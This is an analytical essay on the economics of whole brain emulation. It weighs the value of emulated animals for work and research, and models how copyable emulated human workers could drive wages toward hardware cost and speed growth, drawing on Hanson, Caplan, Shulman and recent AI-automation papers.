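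According to the memo, the brain is also a poor design for office work, because much of it runs a body and evolution could only use learning methods that living cells can carry out. This is plausible, but an employer might still pay $8,000 an hour for an emulation if there were still valuable work that AI couldn't do, or that clients would trust only to a particular person, though most jobs wouldn't be worth that much.

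## What would cheap animal minds be worth?

An emulated mouse would be far cheaper to run than an emulated person, but a real mouse is cheaper still. At 2026 prices, the emulation would cost $600 to $1,200 a day, while a university animal house charges a dollar or two a day for a cage of up to five mice. A live animal also comes with a body, so an emulation is only worth having for what the animal can't offer, such as the ability to be copied after training, or stopped and examined neuron by neuron.

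Emulated animals could make money in three ways. They might do useful work or replace live animals in research, or researchers might learn something from them that ends up in other products.

### Muscle, nose and mind

The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26.5 million horses and mules on farms in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960. Over the same period, the number of farm tractors rose from about 25,000 to 4.7 million. The economist Gregory Clark writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. He notes that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Emulated animals, similarly, would be worth running only if their work earned enough to cover the cost of their hardware.

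People replaced horses with tractors and vans, even though a horse can see a ditch, keep to a road and find its way home. Milk horses learned their rounds and walked on to the next house while the milkman carried bottles to the door. But owners mostly needed pulling power, and a person was already holding the reins, so the horse's judgement added little.

The driver is now the expensive part, so a machine that steers itself is worth more. But satellite guidance already steers tractors on more than half the American land planted with several major crops.

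| Animal | What the body supplies | What the mind supplies | Main rival to an emulated mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draught horse | Pulling power | Footing, keeping to a route | Satellite guidance |
| Detection dog | Nose | Searching, recognising a smell | Software, given a good enough sensor |
| Herding dog | Speed over rough ground | Predicting how livestock will move | The live dog |
| Honeybee | Flight, hairs that carry pollen | Finding flowers and the way home | The live bee |
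| Monkey | Hands | Grasping, climbing, choosing what to pick | Robots that AI controls |

An emulated detection dog would need an artificial nose, and no portable sensor yet matches a dog's nose across so many smells. If engineers built one that did, ordinary software could probably learn to interpret its signals, which would make the emulated brain unnecessary.

Herding depends more on the mind, but the market is small and live dogs are cheap for the work they do. Arnott and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a typical Australian herding dog cost its owner about A$7,800 over its lifetime and did about A$40,000 worth of work. A dog's brain has around two billion neurons, so scaling up from the mouse gives an emulation cost of roughly $800 to $1,500 an hour. At that rate, about one working day of emulation would cost as much as a live dog does over its lifetime, and a robot body would cost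 extra.

Bees are even harder to undercut. Almond growers pay around $200 to rent a hive of some 20,000 bees for the bloom, or about a cent per bee. Emulating even a fly's brain on a shared chip would cost more than a cent within an hour, and a bee's brain is several times larger.

Monkeys have hands and good eyesight, and some Thai farmers train macaques to pick coconuts. Hardly anyone else uses monkeys for work, because they are slow to train, hard to instruct and unreliable. Emulation would solve the training problem, because one trained monkey could be copied any number of times. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected the economics of training uploaded people to resemble those of software, where the first copy is expensive and sellers charge more than the cost of a new copy to recover the investment. Copying would help most with animals that need a lot of training. APOPO,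 a charity that trains giant pouched rats to find landmines, spends about nine months and €6,000 on each rat. With emulations, it would pay for the training only once, but every copy would still need a way to smell the mines.

### How much could the whole economy gain?

Economists have a first-order rule for the effect of making some tasks cheaper, usually credited to Charles Hulten:

*rise in output ≈ s × c*

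Here *s* is the affected tasks' share of total cost and *c* is the fraction by which their cost falls. If an economy spends $2 of every $100 on the affected tasks and their cost halves, it saves $1, which buys about 1 percent more of everything.

A 2 percent share of costs is generous for animal minds. Wages make up about 60 percent of costs in a rich economy. Suppose that a third of paid work is physical and that animal minds in robot bodies could take over a tenth of that, though both figures are guesses. The affected share is 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/10, or 2 percent. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggested that perhaps 20 percent of emulated people would do physical work. Using that figure instead of a third would reduce the share to 1.2 percent.

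The tasks that still need humans limit the gain. If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, output rises by

*1/(1 − s·c) − 1*

and even free animal labour (*c* = 1) can't raise it by more than 1/(1 − *s*) − 1.

| Share of total cost | Gain if the cost halves | Gain if the tasks become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 25% |

The cap is higher if people find new uses for the cheap work. If they keep spending the same share of their income on it as its price falls, output rises by a factor of (1 − *c*)^(−*s*). A 99 percent fall in the cost of 2 percent of tasks would then raise output by nearly 10 percent. But people would have to want more than 100 times as much of the work, which seems unlikely for a task like herding.

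The same limit applies within a single job. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that a dog team screening airport passengers cost roughly $160,000 a year, and much of that pays for the human handler. If the dog accounts for a tenth of the cost, a free dog would make the team 10 percent cheaper. To save more, the airport would have to do without the handler, who decides where to search and what to do when the dog finds something.

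Today's working animals also account for very little spending. American farmers pay beekeepers a few hundred million dollars a year for pollination, which is about 0.001 percent of the US economy. The crops are worth far more, but cheaper bees could save farmers no more than they now pay for pollination.

Replacing the horse was a much bigger change. The economists Richard Steckel and William White estimated that farm mechanisation had raised US output by more than 8 percent by 1954. But farming was a large part of the economy when tractors arrived, and the machines saved human labour as well as horse feed. An emulated horse would save no feed, and it would save labour only if it could replace the driver.

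### Does the value come in a lump?

Hanson expects emulations to have little value until they can do human work, and then to gain most of their value at once. He has argued that a drugged person is a very good emulation of the same person sober, but is worth far less at work. He also sees little value in emulating a worm exactly, which would explain why so few people are trying.

The drug and worm examples make different claims. The drug example is about fidelity, since a copy can be nearly right and still be a poor employee. The worm example is about species. It is less obvious that an animal must be nearly human to be economically valuable, since horses did valuable work for thousands of years. But most of their value came from their muscles, so Hanson's view holds up fairly well for minds alone. It works less well for research, where a partial model can be useful. Shiu and colleagues'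 fly model can't learn, but it made predictions worth testing.

Hanson's 2012 talk gives another reason to expect a lump. He treats an early emulation as an opaque box that an employer has to use whole. Nobody can take out "just the music part" of a human mind. Similarly, a drone company that wanted a pigeon's sense of direction would have to use the pigeon's whole mind, including its fear of hawks.

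A common objection to emulated workers, whether human or animal, is that engineers seldom succeed by copying animals. Planes aren't simulated birds, and cars replaced horses without resembling them. One reply is that horses already existed when cars were invented, so the comparison would be fairer if someone had built horse emulations before cars. This reply reasonably defends human emulations if they arrive before machines can do most human work. It doesn't defend animal emulations, because machines that replace animals, such as cars, already exist.

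In a post published alongside his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg wrote that many people in robotics and AI are happy without biological realism and would prefer the smallest simulation they can get.

### Could trainers or breeders do better?

People could perhaps modify a dog or monkey emulation to make it more useful. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of copied human minds, or "ems". Hanson expects brains to remain so poorly understood that people can make only a limited set of useful tweaks. They might expand or shrink particular brain regions, or weaken inclinations such as parenting. His chapter summaries don't mention animal emulations, but the same assumptions would apply to them.

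One commenter in a 2011 discussion of *Intelligence explosion analysis draft* was more hopeful, and proposed joining animal brains to narrow AI, software that does one kind of task. An emulated parakeet connected to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, would make "a rather useful receptionist", and a partly enhanced horse might become a janitor. The reasoning was better than the examples suggest. Narrow software couldn't determine when its methods applied, whereas even a parakeet has a little general intelligence and might supply that judgement.

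Another commenter replied that such a hybrid would be just another narrow AI, and that its conventional rivals would also have improved by the time anyone could build it. An emulation also uses computing power on biological detail that a machine built for the job can leave out. Fifteen years later, the reply looks right, since language models now choose between tools by themselves and can talk to visitors.

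Selective breeding is another possibility. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, bred from the friendliest foxes on a fur farm and had some strikingly tame ones within ten generations. Someone running emulations could copy a trained animal and test the copies without waiting for any to grow up. But Belyaev relied on genetic variation already present among his foxes, and copies of one scanned fox would all start out identical. The breeder would have to scan many foxes or alter the copies at random.

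Most random changes to a complicated system make it worse or do nothing. Brains can survive large changes, as optimists point out, and some people function well after surgeons remove a hemisphere. But that isn't evidence that such changes improve brains. Testing 1,000 variants of an emulated mouse for 100 hours each would cost $2.6 million to $5 million per generation, and many of the failed variants might suffer, if emulated mice can.

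Gradient descent would usually be faster, because it calculates which way to adjust each connection instead of guessing. But a mouse brain trained this way to pack boxes would be an ordinary AI system with an unusual starting point. Enlarging the brain would also be difficult. In a growing animal, development and experience wire up the new cells, but modellers don't yet know the rules for either, and they can't teach anything to an emulation whose connections are fixed.

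### Robots that AI already controls

In 1994, Hanson thought brains would keep an advantage in physical work because they seemed especially good at it compared with the software people wrote. This is also the best argument that animal minds would be valuable, since a squirrel moves through branches better than any robot even though it can't do accounts.

AI is catching up here too. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept. A robot that fails 4 percent of the time would probably still need somebody nearby. General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten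 tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

These results leave plenty of room for a better controller, but an emulated animal probably wouldn't be it. A factory can tell an AI system in words which parts to pack, but it would have to train an emulated animal with rewards, or put a language model in charge and use the animal only for balance and grip. Specialised controllers are also an option for those jobs, and even Eon's virtual fly relies on them to walk.

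An emulated fly brain might be able to control a drone, but on today's hardware it would need far more power than a real one. A fly steers through clutter and dodges a swatter with a brain smaller than a poppy seed that uses hardly any power. Its small size and low power use come from the tissue, and an emulation copies only what the tissue computes. Even one H100 needs more power than a small drone could supply. The drone could leave the emulation on the ground and fly by radio, much as Hanson imagined uploads operating distant bodies, but then it would depend on a fast and reliable link. Low-power brain-inspired chips might eventually solve this, but they could also run a small network trained only to fly, which would be cheaper than emulating a whole fly brain, including its circuits for courtship and grooming.

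Belkin (2026), in *Lena, or the road not taken*, goes further and doubts that there will ever be economic demand for simulated human brains, because AI already matches or exceeds fictional uploads at many of their tasks. Demand for simulated animal brains seems no more likely.

### Experiments without live animals

Research is a more likely use. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians hope for a way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments quickly, and Schons suggests running at least some experiments digitally before trying them on living animals. US law has allowed drug developers since December 2022 to use computer models in place of some animal tests before a human trial.

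Saving money on mice isn't a good reason to emulate them. Some antidepressants take weeks to work, and a six-week trial lasts about 1,000 hours. At about $26 to $50 per simulated hour, each emulated mouse would cost $26,000 to $50,000. Running the emulation faster would shorten the trial but wouldn't make it much cheaper, since each simulated hour needs the same computation.

The advantage of an emulated mouse is experimental control. A researcher could copy it 100 times, give half the copies a drug and know that all of them started out identical. In an ordinary trial, the number of animals needed rises in proportion to the variance in their results. If three-quarters of that variance comes from differences between individual mice, using identical copies would cut the number needed by three-quarters. But the result would apply to only one mouse, so the researcher would still have to repeat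 the test on copies of several others.

Drug trials also require more from an emulation than most other uses. Drugs act on receptors, which point neurons don't have. Testing an antidepressant that works over weeks requires accurate update rules, and emulating only the brain can't show whether the drug is toxic to the liver. Even a perfect mouse emulation would only show what happens in mice, and many drugs that work in mice fail in people.

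The gain would be larger if the emulation showed why a drug works in mice, because developers could then judge whether the same mechanism exists in humans. Late-stage trials can cost tens of millions of dollars. If each cost $50 million, avoiding 20 trials that would have failed would save the $1 billion that Schons projects for a first mouse emulation.

### Knowledge that ends up elsewhere

Schons compares emulations to pipettes and chromatography, which helped scientists find useful things in nature and use them. Emulations would do the same for nature's solutions to computational problems. Ordinary neuroscience has already produced examples. The neural networks that made computers good at recognising images owe part of their layered design to studies of the cat's visual cortex around 1960, and Opteran, a British company, sells robot navigation software based on research into insect brains.

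This kind of value doesn't depend on emulations being cheap to run. Once researchers understand how a bee keeps track of its way home, a drone maker can program the method into an ordinary chip and no longer needs the emulation. If the emulation remains the opaque box Hanson describes, the company has to run all of it, which would probably be too expensive, so few emulated bees would be used commercially in either case.

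The knowledge is also hard to value. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that investing $100 million in emulation now would bring forward advanced AI by only about a day, even on generous assumptions. If such AI eventually added $10 trillion a year to world output, getting it a day sooner would be worth about $27 billion. This estimate is far too rough to justify an investment, but it suggests that the knowledge could be worth more than all the work emulated animals might do. The investors would probably capture little of that value, because anyone can copy a published method.

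### When an exact copy is the point

Customers who want a particular animal would still have a reason to buy an emulation as AI improves. ViaGen, a Texas company, charges about $50,000 to clone a dog, and the clone shares the dog's genes but none of its memories. An emulation would have the memories but no body. Some owners would pay for that, but at hundreds of dollars an hour they could afford only short visits. An AI imitation trained on videos of the dog might satisfy most of them.

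Pest control could be a more practical market. A company that designs mosquito traps needs to know what a mosquito would do, including its mistakes, so software that flies better than a mosquito is no substitute. The company could test thousands of designs on an emulation and build only the best few. Live mosquitoes cost almost nothing, though, so emulation would pay mainly where real tests are slow or dangerous, as with a disease-carrying species that hasn't yet reached the country.

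## What would cheap human minds do to wages and growth?

Emulated people could take over most paid work, so they would affect the economy far more than emulated animals would. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that copying workers would push wages down to the cost of running a copy, and that total output and the income of capital owners would grow much faster than they do now.

### Why copying pushes wages down

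Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy can start in debt for its hardware, as long as its wages cover the repayments. Each copy then faces the same choice, so copying continues until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest level she would accept.

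Hanson's argument requires only a few emulated lawyers to think this way, provided they can't agree to limit their numbers. The others can refuse to be copied, but they will lose work to copies of those who agreed. The floor on wages is the cost of hardware and electricity, because an emulation that earns less than that can't keep running.

Human lawyers would face the same competition. If an emulation costs *c* an hour to run and does *m* times as much work as a human, then in any job that emulations can do,

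*human wage ≤ c / m*

If an emulation cost $40 an hour and did the work of four people, a human competing with it could charge at most $10 an hour. An emulation on today's hardware would cost an estimated $40,000 an hour, which would put few human wages at risk.

### Workers who are also capital

A simple model shows why growth would speed up. Suppose output *Y* depends on capital *K*, such as factories and tools, and on labour, which comes from *H* humans and *E* emulations:

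*Y = A·K^β·(H + E)^(1−β)*

*A* is the level of technology, and *β* is capital's share of income. The hardware for one emulation costs *q*, so total capital is *W = K + qE*. Investors buy whichever kind of capital pays more, until a dollar of factories and a dollar of emulation hardware earn the same return *r*. Once emulations far outnumber human workers, this happens when a share *β* of all capital is in factories and the rest is in emulations. Then

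*Y = r·W*,  *r = A·β^β·((1−β)/q)^(1−β)*,  *wage = r·q*

Today, doubling the number of factories without doubling the number of workers gives less than twice the output. With emulations, investors can double both, so output doubles and each new dollar of capital earns as much as the last. Economists call this an AK model. The wage equals the cost of renting the hardware, which is the hardware's price times the return on capital.

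The table uses round numbers close to American ones. Each worker starts with $450,000 of capital, produces $150,000 a year and is paid $90,000 of that, while capital returns 13 percent a year (*β* = 0.4). Investors start building emulations when the hardware to replace one full-time worker costs less than $675,000.

| Hardware for one emulation | Return on capital | Yearly wage | Doubling time if owners reinvest everything |
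|---|---|---|---|
| $675,000 | 13% | $90,000 | 5 years |
| $45,000 | 68% | $30,000 | 12 months |
| $4,500 | 270% | $12,000 | 3 months |
| $450 | 1,070% | $5,000 | 24 days |

If owners reinvest only half of output, the doubling times are twice as long. The model leaves out the costs of electricity and of replacing worn-out equipment, and it extrapolates today's production function far beyond the range that any data support.

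A more careful version comes from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). His model counts ordinary computers separately, assumes that expanding all inputs together brings diminishing returns, and holds the interest rate constant. Steady growth is then

*growth = (a + α·h + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)*

Here *a* is the growth of general technology (1 percent a year), *h* is human population growth (1.5 percent) and *p* is how fast hardware prices fall. Hanson assumed they halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35 percent. Other capital has a share *β* of 0.5. Before machines can replace workers, human labour's share *α* is 0.25 and computers' share *γ* is 0.02. Afterwards, computers' share is 0.27 and human labour's is zero. Growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year, so the economy doubles in 18 months instead of 16 years. Wages fall as fast as hardware prices, halving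 every two years.

Almost all of this acceleration comes from falling hardware prices. If they halved every four years, the same formula would give 25 percent growth. If they stopped falling, it would give 4.3 percent, the same as before emulations arrived.

### What monthly doubling would require

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson chose a much shorter doubling time, one month. An economy that doubles every month grows by 12 × ln 2, or about 830 percent a year continuously compounded, and is 4,096 times as large after a year. To keep up with this growth, capital has to return at least 830 percent a year even if its owners consume nothing, and 1,660 percent if they consume half of the return. In the simple model, a return of 830 percent requires emulation hardware that costs about $700 per worker.

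| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth rate, continuously compounded | Size after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Hanson's figure for today | 4.6% | 1.05 times |
| 18 months | Hanson's 2001 model | 45% | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | *The Age of Em* | 830% | 4,096 times |
| 1 week | A faster case in his 2012 talk | 3,600% | 4.5 quadrillion times |

High returns aren't enough if the equipment takes a long time to build. If new capital starts producing only after a delay *T*, and owners reinvest everything, the growth rate *g* satisfies

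*g = r·e^(−gT)*

With a return of 830 percent and no delay, the economy doubles every month. A three-month delay, roughly the time a chip spends in a modern factory, increases the doubling time to 2.4 months. A two-year delay, about the time needed to build such a factory quickly, increases it to eight months.

Hanson's evidence that factories could grow faster includes a 3D printer that makes about half of its own parts in three days. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib (2016), Hanson calculates that the printer could copy itself in a week if the other parts were as quick to make, or in five weeks if they took ten times as long. But the parts such printers can't make include motors and electronics, which come from long supply chains. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, claims more generally that factories can already double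 physical capital in weeks to months, and that slow workforce growth is what holds the economy back. This may be true of simple machinery, but an economy of emulations would depend on chip factories, which are among the slowest to build.

### The argument from past growth eras

Hanson's other argument for very fast growth comes from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides the human past into three eras. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, farming economies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each change of era made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Another change of the same size, he writes, would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

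The arithmetic gives a slower economy. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months, so the range the pattern suggests includes one month but not one week.

The pattern also rests on only two transitions, or four if we include Hanson's more speculative eras for the universe and for animal brains. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* calls Hanson's paper on these eras the main attempt its author knows of to explore a further jump. A commenter discussing *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had modelled the same history, thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate.

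In the 2001 paper, Hanson reported a median prediction, based on historical trends, that the world economy would shift around 2025 to doubling every one to two years. He warned of large uncertainties, and in late 2026 the economy still takes about 20 years to double.

Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, and would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people could have made the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry. He says obstacles delayed those jumps but didn't prevent them, and that the first city or nation to remove the obstacles to emulations might quickly dominate the world.

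Hanson's reply counts against Caplan's prediction that growth wouldn't even double, since growth has risen by far more than that before, but it doesn't support any particular speed. People had centuries to change their laws and cities during the Industrial Revolution, whereas people in an economy that doubles monthly would have to make a century's worth of such changes in less than a year.

### Train one, copy a million

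Copying would do more than add workers. It would also change which people do the work and how they learn it.

As with emulated animals, an employer would pay for training only once. Ten years of full-time training at today's estimated running cost would cost $800 million, or $800 per copy across a million copies. Employers could also train several candidates and copy only the best. In his 2012 talk, Hanson imagined a workforce made up mostly of copies of a few hundred people, selected from seven billion. An average human would then compete with copies of the world's best lawyer, and *m* in the wage formula above would be large.

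Relying on so few people has drawbacks. Hanson expected large families of copies to do well in jobs like contract law, where clients value a standard product with a known reputation, and less well in creative work, which benefits from a variety of minds. Theft would also be a serious problem, because whoever stole one copy could make millions more.

Emulations can also split a day's work among short-lived copies. Hanson describes an emulated plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers a life of two-hour working days, although the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing a day. A software designer could likewise plan a system, split into copies that each write one part, and leave one copy to test the whole.

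Fast emulations could replace some managers. A firm in which every boss has four subordinates can have 341 employees on five levels, with 21 people on the top three. Hanson suggests replacing those 21 with one emulation that runs 21 times as fast, which would also remove the need for meetings among them. He assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed, up to millions of times human speed. On present hardware, the limit for a human emulation is about five times human speed, so fast managers are much less certain than the ability to copy emulations.

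### Groups of copies that act as one

Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour groups of copied emulations whose members are willing to be deleted to advance the group's shared aims. He calls these groups superorganisms.

The group can save a copy of a worker at their most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete it afterwards, so it never pays for hardware while someone is tired or asleep. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best-trained one and delete the rest. Because members return to a saved state before their values drift, they could trust each other without contracts.

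Deleting emulated workers also erases what they have learned. Hanson noted in a reply to a reader at Econlib that in many jobs people learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. Starting again with a fresh copy therefore works better for a chess problem than for a long negotiation.

It is also uncertain who would agree to this, though employers would need only a few willing people. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. That copy remembers everything, but a deleted worker loses whatever happened since the last save, and the survey didn't cover that case.

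A superorganism could be an exception to Hanson's prediction about wages, because it could limit its own numbers and charge more than its running cost. Competition would limit the markup. If the next-best group could do the same work at a 10 percent higher cost, the superorganism couldn't charge more than about 10 percent above its own cost.

### Would employers copy docile people?

Caplan's main objection to *The Age of Em* is that Hanson's emulated workers are too much like ordinary people. Employers choose whom to copy, so he expects them to choose humble workaholics who obey without complaint. In a later post at Econlib, he argues that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law would let their owners treat them as slaves. An owner could make a few dozen copies, use life-or-death incentives to find out what they can do, and then punish any copy that does less. If this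 is right, Caplan says, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details are wrong.

Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine and physical labour, and that nobody gets the best out of top scientists or managers by torturing them. Caplan counters with Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb, though he accepts that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was normally unproductive. Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, adds that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

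That protects the volunteers only if someone enforces the terms after the scan, when they can no longer withdraw. Hanson himself warned in 1994 that thieves might torture stolen copies into working.

Another reply, from the commenter Peter McCluskey, is that owners couldn't supervise slaves who think much faster than they do. If an owner checks once a day, workers running about a thousand times faster than humans go about three years of their own time between inspections. But at five times human speed they go only five days, so this protection would disappear on hardware like today's.

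Whether emulations are slaves or free makes little difference to wages. Both need the same hardware, so competition pushes the price of their work down to the same running cost. Their status does affect who keeps any income above that cost.

Caplan also dislikes how Hanson writes about subsistence wages. Hanson notes that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived at subsistence level. Caplan replies that this would hardly comfort a parent whose child was about to live that way. Hanson answers that he meant to add perspective, not to reassure. He also expects that poor emulations won't suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, since they subsist on computers, energy and cooling.

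Hanson says that most of an emulation economy's output would be subsistence in this sense, the minimum it needs to keep running. Output could therefore double every month while most of it went into housing more workers rather than improving anybody's life.

### Land and energy

The simple model assumes that investors can build more of everything. They can't build more land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) adds land to the production function as a fixed input *N*:

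*Y = A·L^a·K^b·N^c*,  *a + b + c = 1*

If labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by 2^(−*c*), where *c* is land's share of income. If that share is 5 percent, each doubling lowers wages by about 3.4 percent. This hardly matters at today's pace of growth, but 12 doublings in one year would cut wages by a third. The return on capital would fall by the same proportion, so growth would slow as well.

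The post is mainly about machines that can do all human work, but its argument also applies to emulations. It estimates a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Better technology could keep wages up for a long time, but the post predicts that innovation will eventually run into physical limits. Wages would then fall towards the cost of a machine's energy, which might be less than the cost of a person's food.

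Energy limits could stop the economy's monthly doubling much sooner. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and about 173,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every month, it would exceed that sunlight in just over 13 months. Using energy more efficiently would delay this somewhat. Hanson's forecast partly allows for such limits, since he expects the era of monthly doubling to last only a year or two before something else changes.

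### Taxes and limits on copying

Governments could ban or restrict copying. Hanson prefers a tax, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out, because a ban would also prevent the gains. A tax of *t* per hour of emulated work raises the most a human can charge from *c/m* to (*c + t*)/*m*. If a government took a tenth of output and recipients spent it all, growth would slow by a tenth, and a monthly doubling would take about 34 days. Hanson conceded that, if income is counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

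A country with heavier restrictions than its competitors would fall behind them economically. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one economy doubles every month while the other country's rules limit it to doubling every two months. After a year, the first economy is 64 times as large as the second. Shulman expects such gaps to make countries abandon their restrictions unless some global authority can enforce them everywhere.

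Hanson also predicts a large black market in banned copies, but that depends on cheap hardware. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips and several megawatts of power would be easy to find, so a ban might work at first and get harder to enforce as computers improved.

### Would the workers stay human?

Critics commonly object that Hanson's picture of emulations as opaque boxes wouldn't stay accurate for long, because any employer who found a profitable alteration would use it and the others would have to follow. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Hanson quotes in his summary of the debate, fears that competition will keep creating opportunities to gain an advantage by sacrificing human values. One of Caplan's readers suggested experimenting on copies to find out what makes them intelligent, then removing everything else.

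Hanson replies that no known part of the brain both produces self-awareness and can be removed without harming the rest. That is a fair answer for the first emulations, but researchers could run a million experiments on copies without first understanding the brain. Shulman expects most alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. If the gains were large, competition could spread even changes that risked insanity or altered the emulations' values.

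This worsens the wage outlook for unaltered people, since every improvement raises *m*. It could also invalidate Hanson's detailed predictions about how emulations would live. He accepted in 1994 that many of the consequences he described might no longer apply once people could modify brains substantially.

### What biological humans would live on

In Hanson's scenario, most humans can't live on their wages, but those who own shares, land or buildings become rich. He compares them to retirees. The next table applies the simple model to a human worker who earns $90,000 before emulations arrive.

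| Hardware for one emulation | Income with no savings | With $50,000 of capital | With $450,000 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None built yet | $90,000 | $97,000 | $150,000 |
| $45,000 | $30,000 | $64,000 | $335,000 |
| $4,500 | $12,000 | $147,000 | $1.2 million |
| $450 | $5,000 | $541,000 | $4.8 million |

When hardware costs $45,000, a worker needs about $110,000 of capital to end up better off. When it costs $450, about $8,000 is enough, because the return on capital is much higher. People with small savings therefore do better if growth is extremely fast. They do worst if emulations are cheap but growth is slow, which could happen if land, energy or regulation kept returns low.

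Returns on capital, however high, would not help people who own none. The World Inequality Report estimated in 2022 that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2 percent of its wealth. Hanson's early advice was to diversify, and even to sell shares in one's future wages while they were still worth something. Few people could follow that advice today, and those whose only asset is a house would depend on local property values. People who own neither a house nor other capital would need public support, or a share in capital that the state owned on their behalf.

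If emulations own property, humans would get richer but hold a shrinking share of total wealth. Suppose both groups earn a continuously compounded return of 830 percent a year, and emulations reinvest all of it while humans spend a tenth. Human wealth would grow about 1,800-fold in a year, but the ratio of human to emulation wealth would fall by more than half.

Humans might also lose their property by force. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave it alone because they rely on the same courts and banks, just as workers today don't band together to rob pensioners. Caplan points out that very fast emulations live through many generations in one human year. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, and a year contains about 100 generations, the chance per year is around 40 percent. Hanson replies that he offers a reasonable hope and few guarantees. At five times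 human speed, however, a year contains only about a fifth of a generation, so Caplan's 0.5 percent chance per generation gives a yearly risk of roughly 0.1 percent.

### Newer models, and competition from AI

Economists have recently returned to these questions because of AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all human work if given enough computation. In the long run,

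*wage = (value of a unit of computation) × (computation needed to replace the worker)*

This is close to Hanson's running-cost result. Output grows as fast as the supply of computation, and labour's share of income falls towards zero because the number of workers stays the same while computation keeps growing.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up higher than before. His proof imagines some workers moving to a zone without advanced AI. They could produce what they used to there, so the market must pay them at least as much to stay. The proof assumes that computation and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers also need land or factories, they can't take these along without paying what AI firms would pay for them. Restrepo's result then holds only for wages plus the income from those other inputs. In the table above, likewise, workers who own an average amount of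 capital gain, while those who own none lose.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) shows that wages can rise or fall depending on such assumptions. If output doubles whenever capital and labour both double, adding robots is like adding people who bring their own tools, and wages needn't change. Wages rise if robots take a lot of capital to build and fall if robots are cheap. They can also fall if investors move money from tools that help humans into machines that work alone. Cheap emulations in a world where land is scarce would meet several of the conditions for falling wages.

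Tasks may become cheap at different rates. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to physical tasks that need far more computation than mental ones. Humans could keep such jobs for a long time, but they would keep them forever only if automation is impossible or computation stops growing. In 1994, Hanson similarly expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers'.

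Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 percent higher by 2030, and wages for mental work are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other jobs grow faster than they otherwise would. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects automation to raise wages until it reaches some threshold, and then to make them collapse.

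Hanson's original argument assumed that AI would remain hard to build, so copying brains would be the first way to mass-produce skilled labour. If cheaper AI already does most of the work, AI sets the price of skilled labour. Wages may still fall and capital owners may still get rich, but because of AI rather than emulations.

Emulations would matter more if AI could do almost everything and the remaining human tasks held back the rest of the economy. In Hanson's 2001 model, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18 when jobs that only humans can do keep a 5 percent share. Emulations would remove that delay if they could do those jobs. But some of the jobs may exist because customers want a biological human, and even a perfect copy wouldn't satisfy those customers.

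## Would the order of arrival change the economic outcome?

Hanson's models of wages and growth begin with emulations that already work and cost less than people. How suddenly the economy would get there depends on which of the necessary technologies matures last. Hanson set the transition aside in his 2012 talk, but he named the same three requirements as Sandberg: computing, scanning and models of brain cells.

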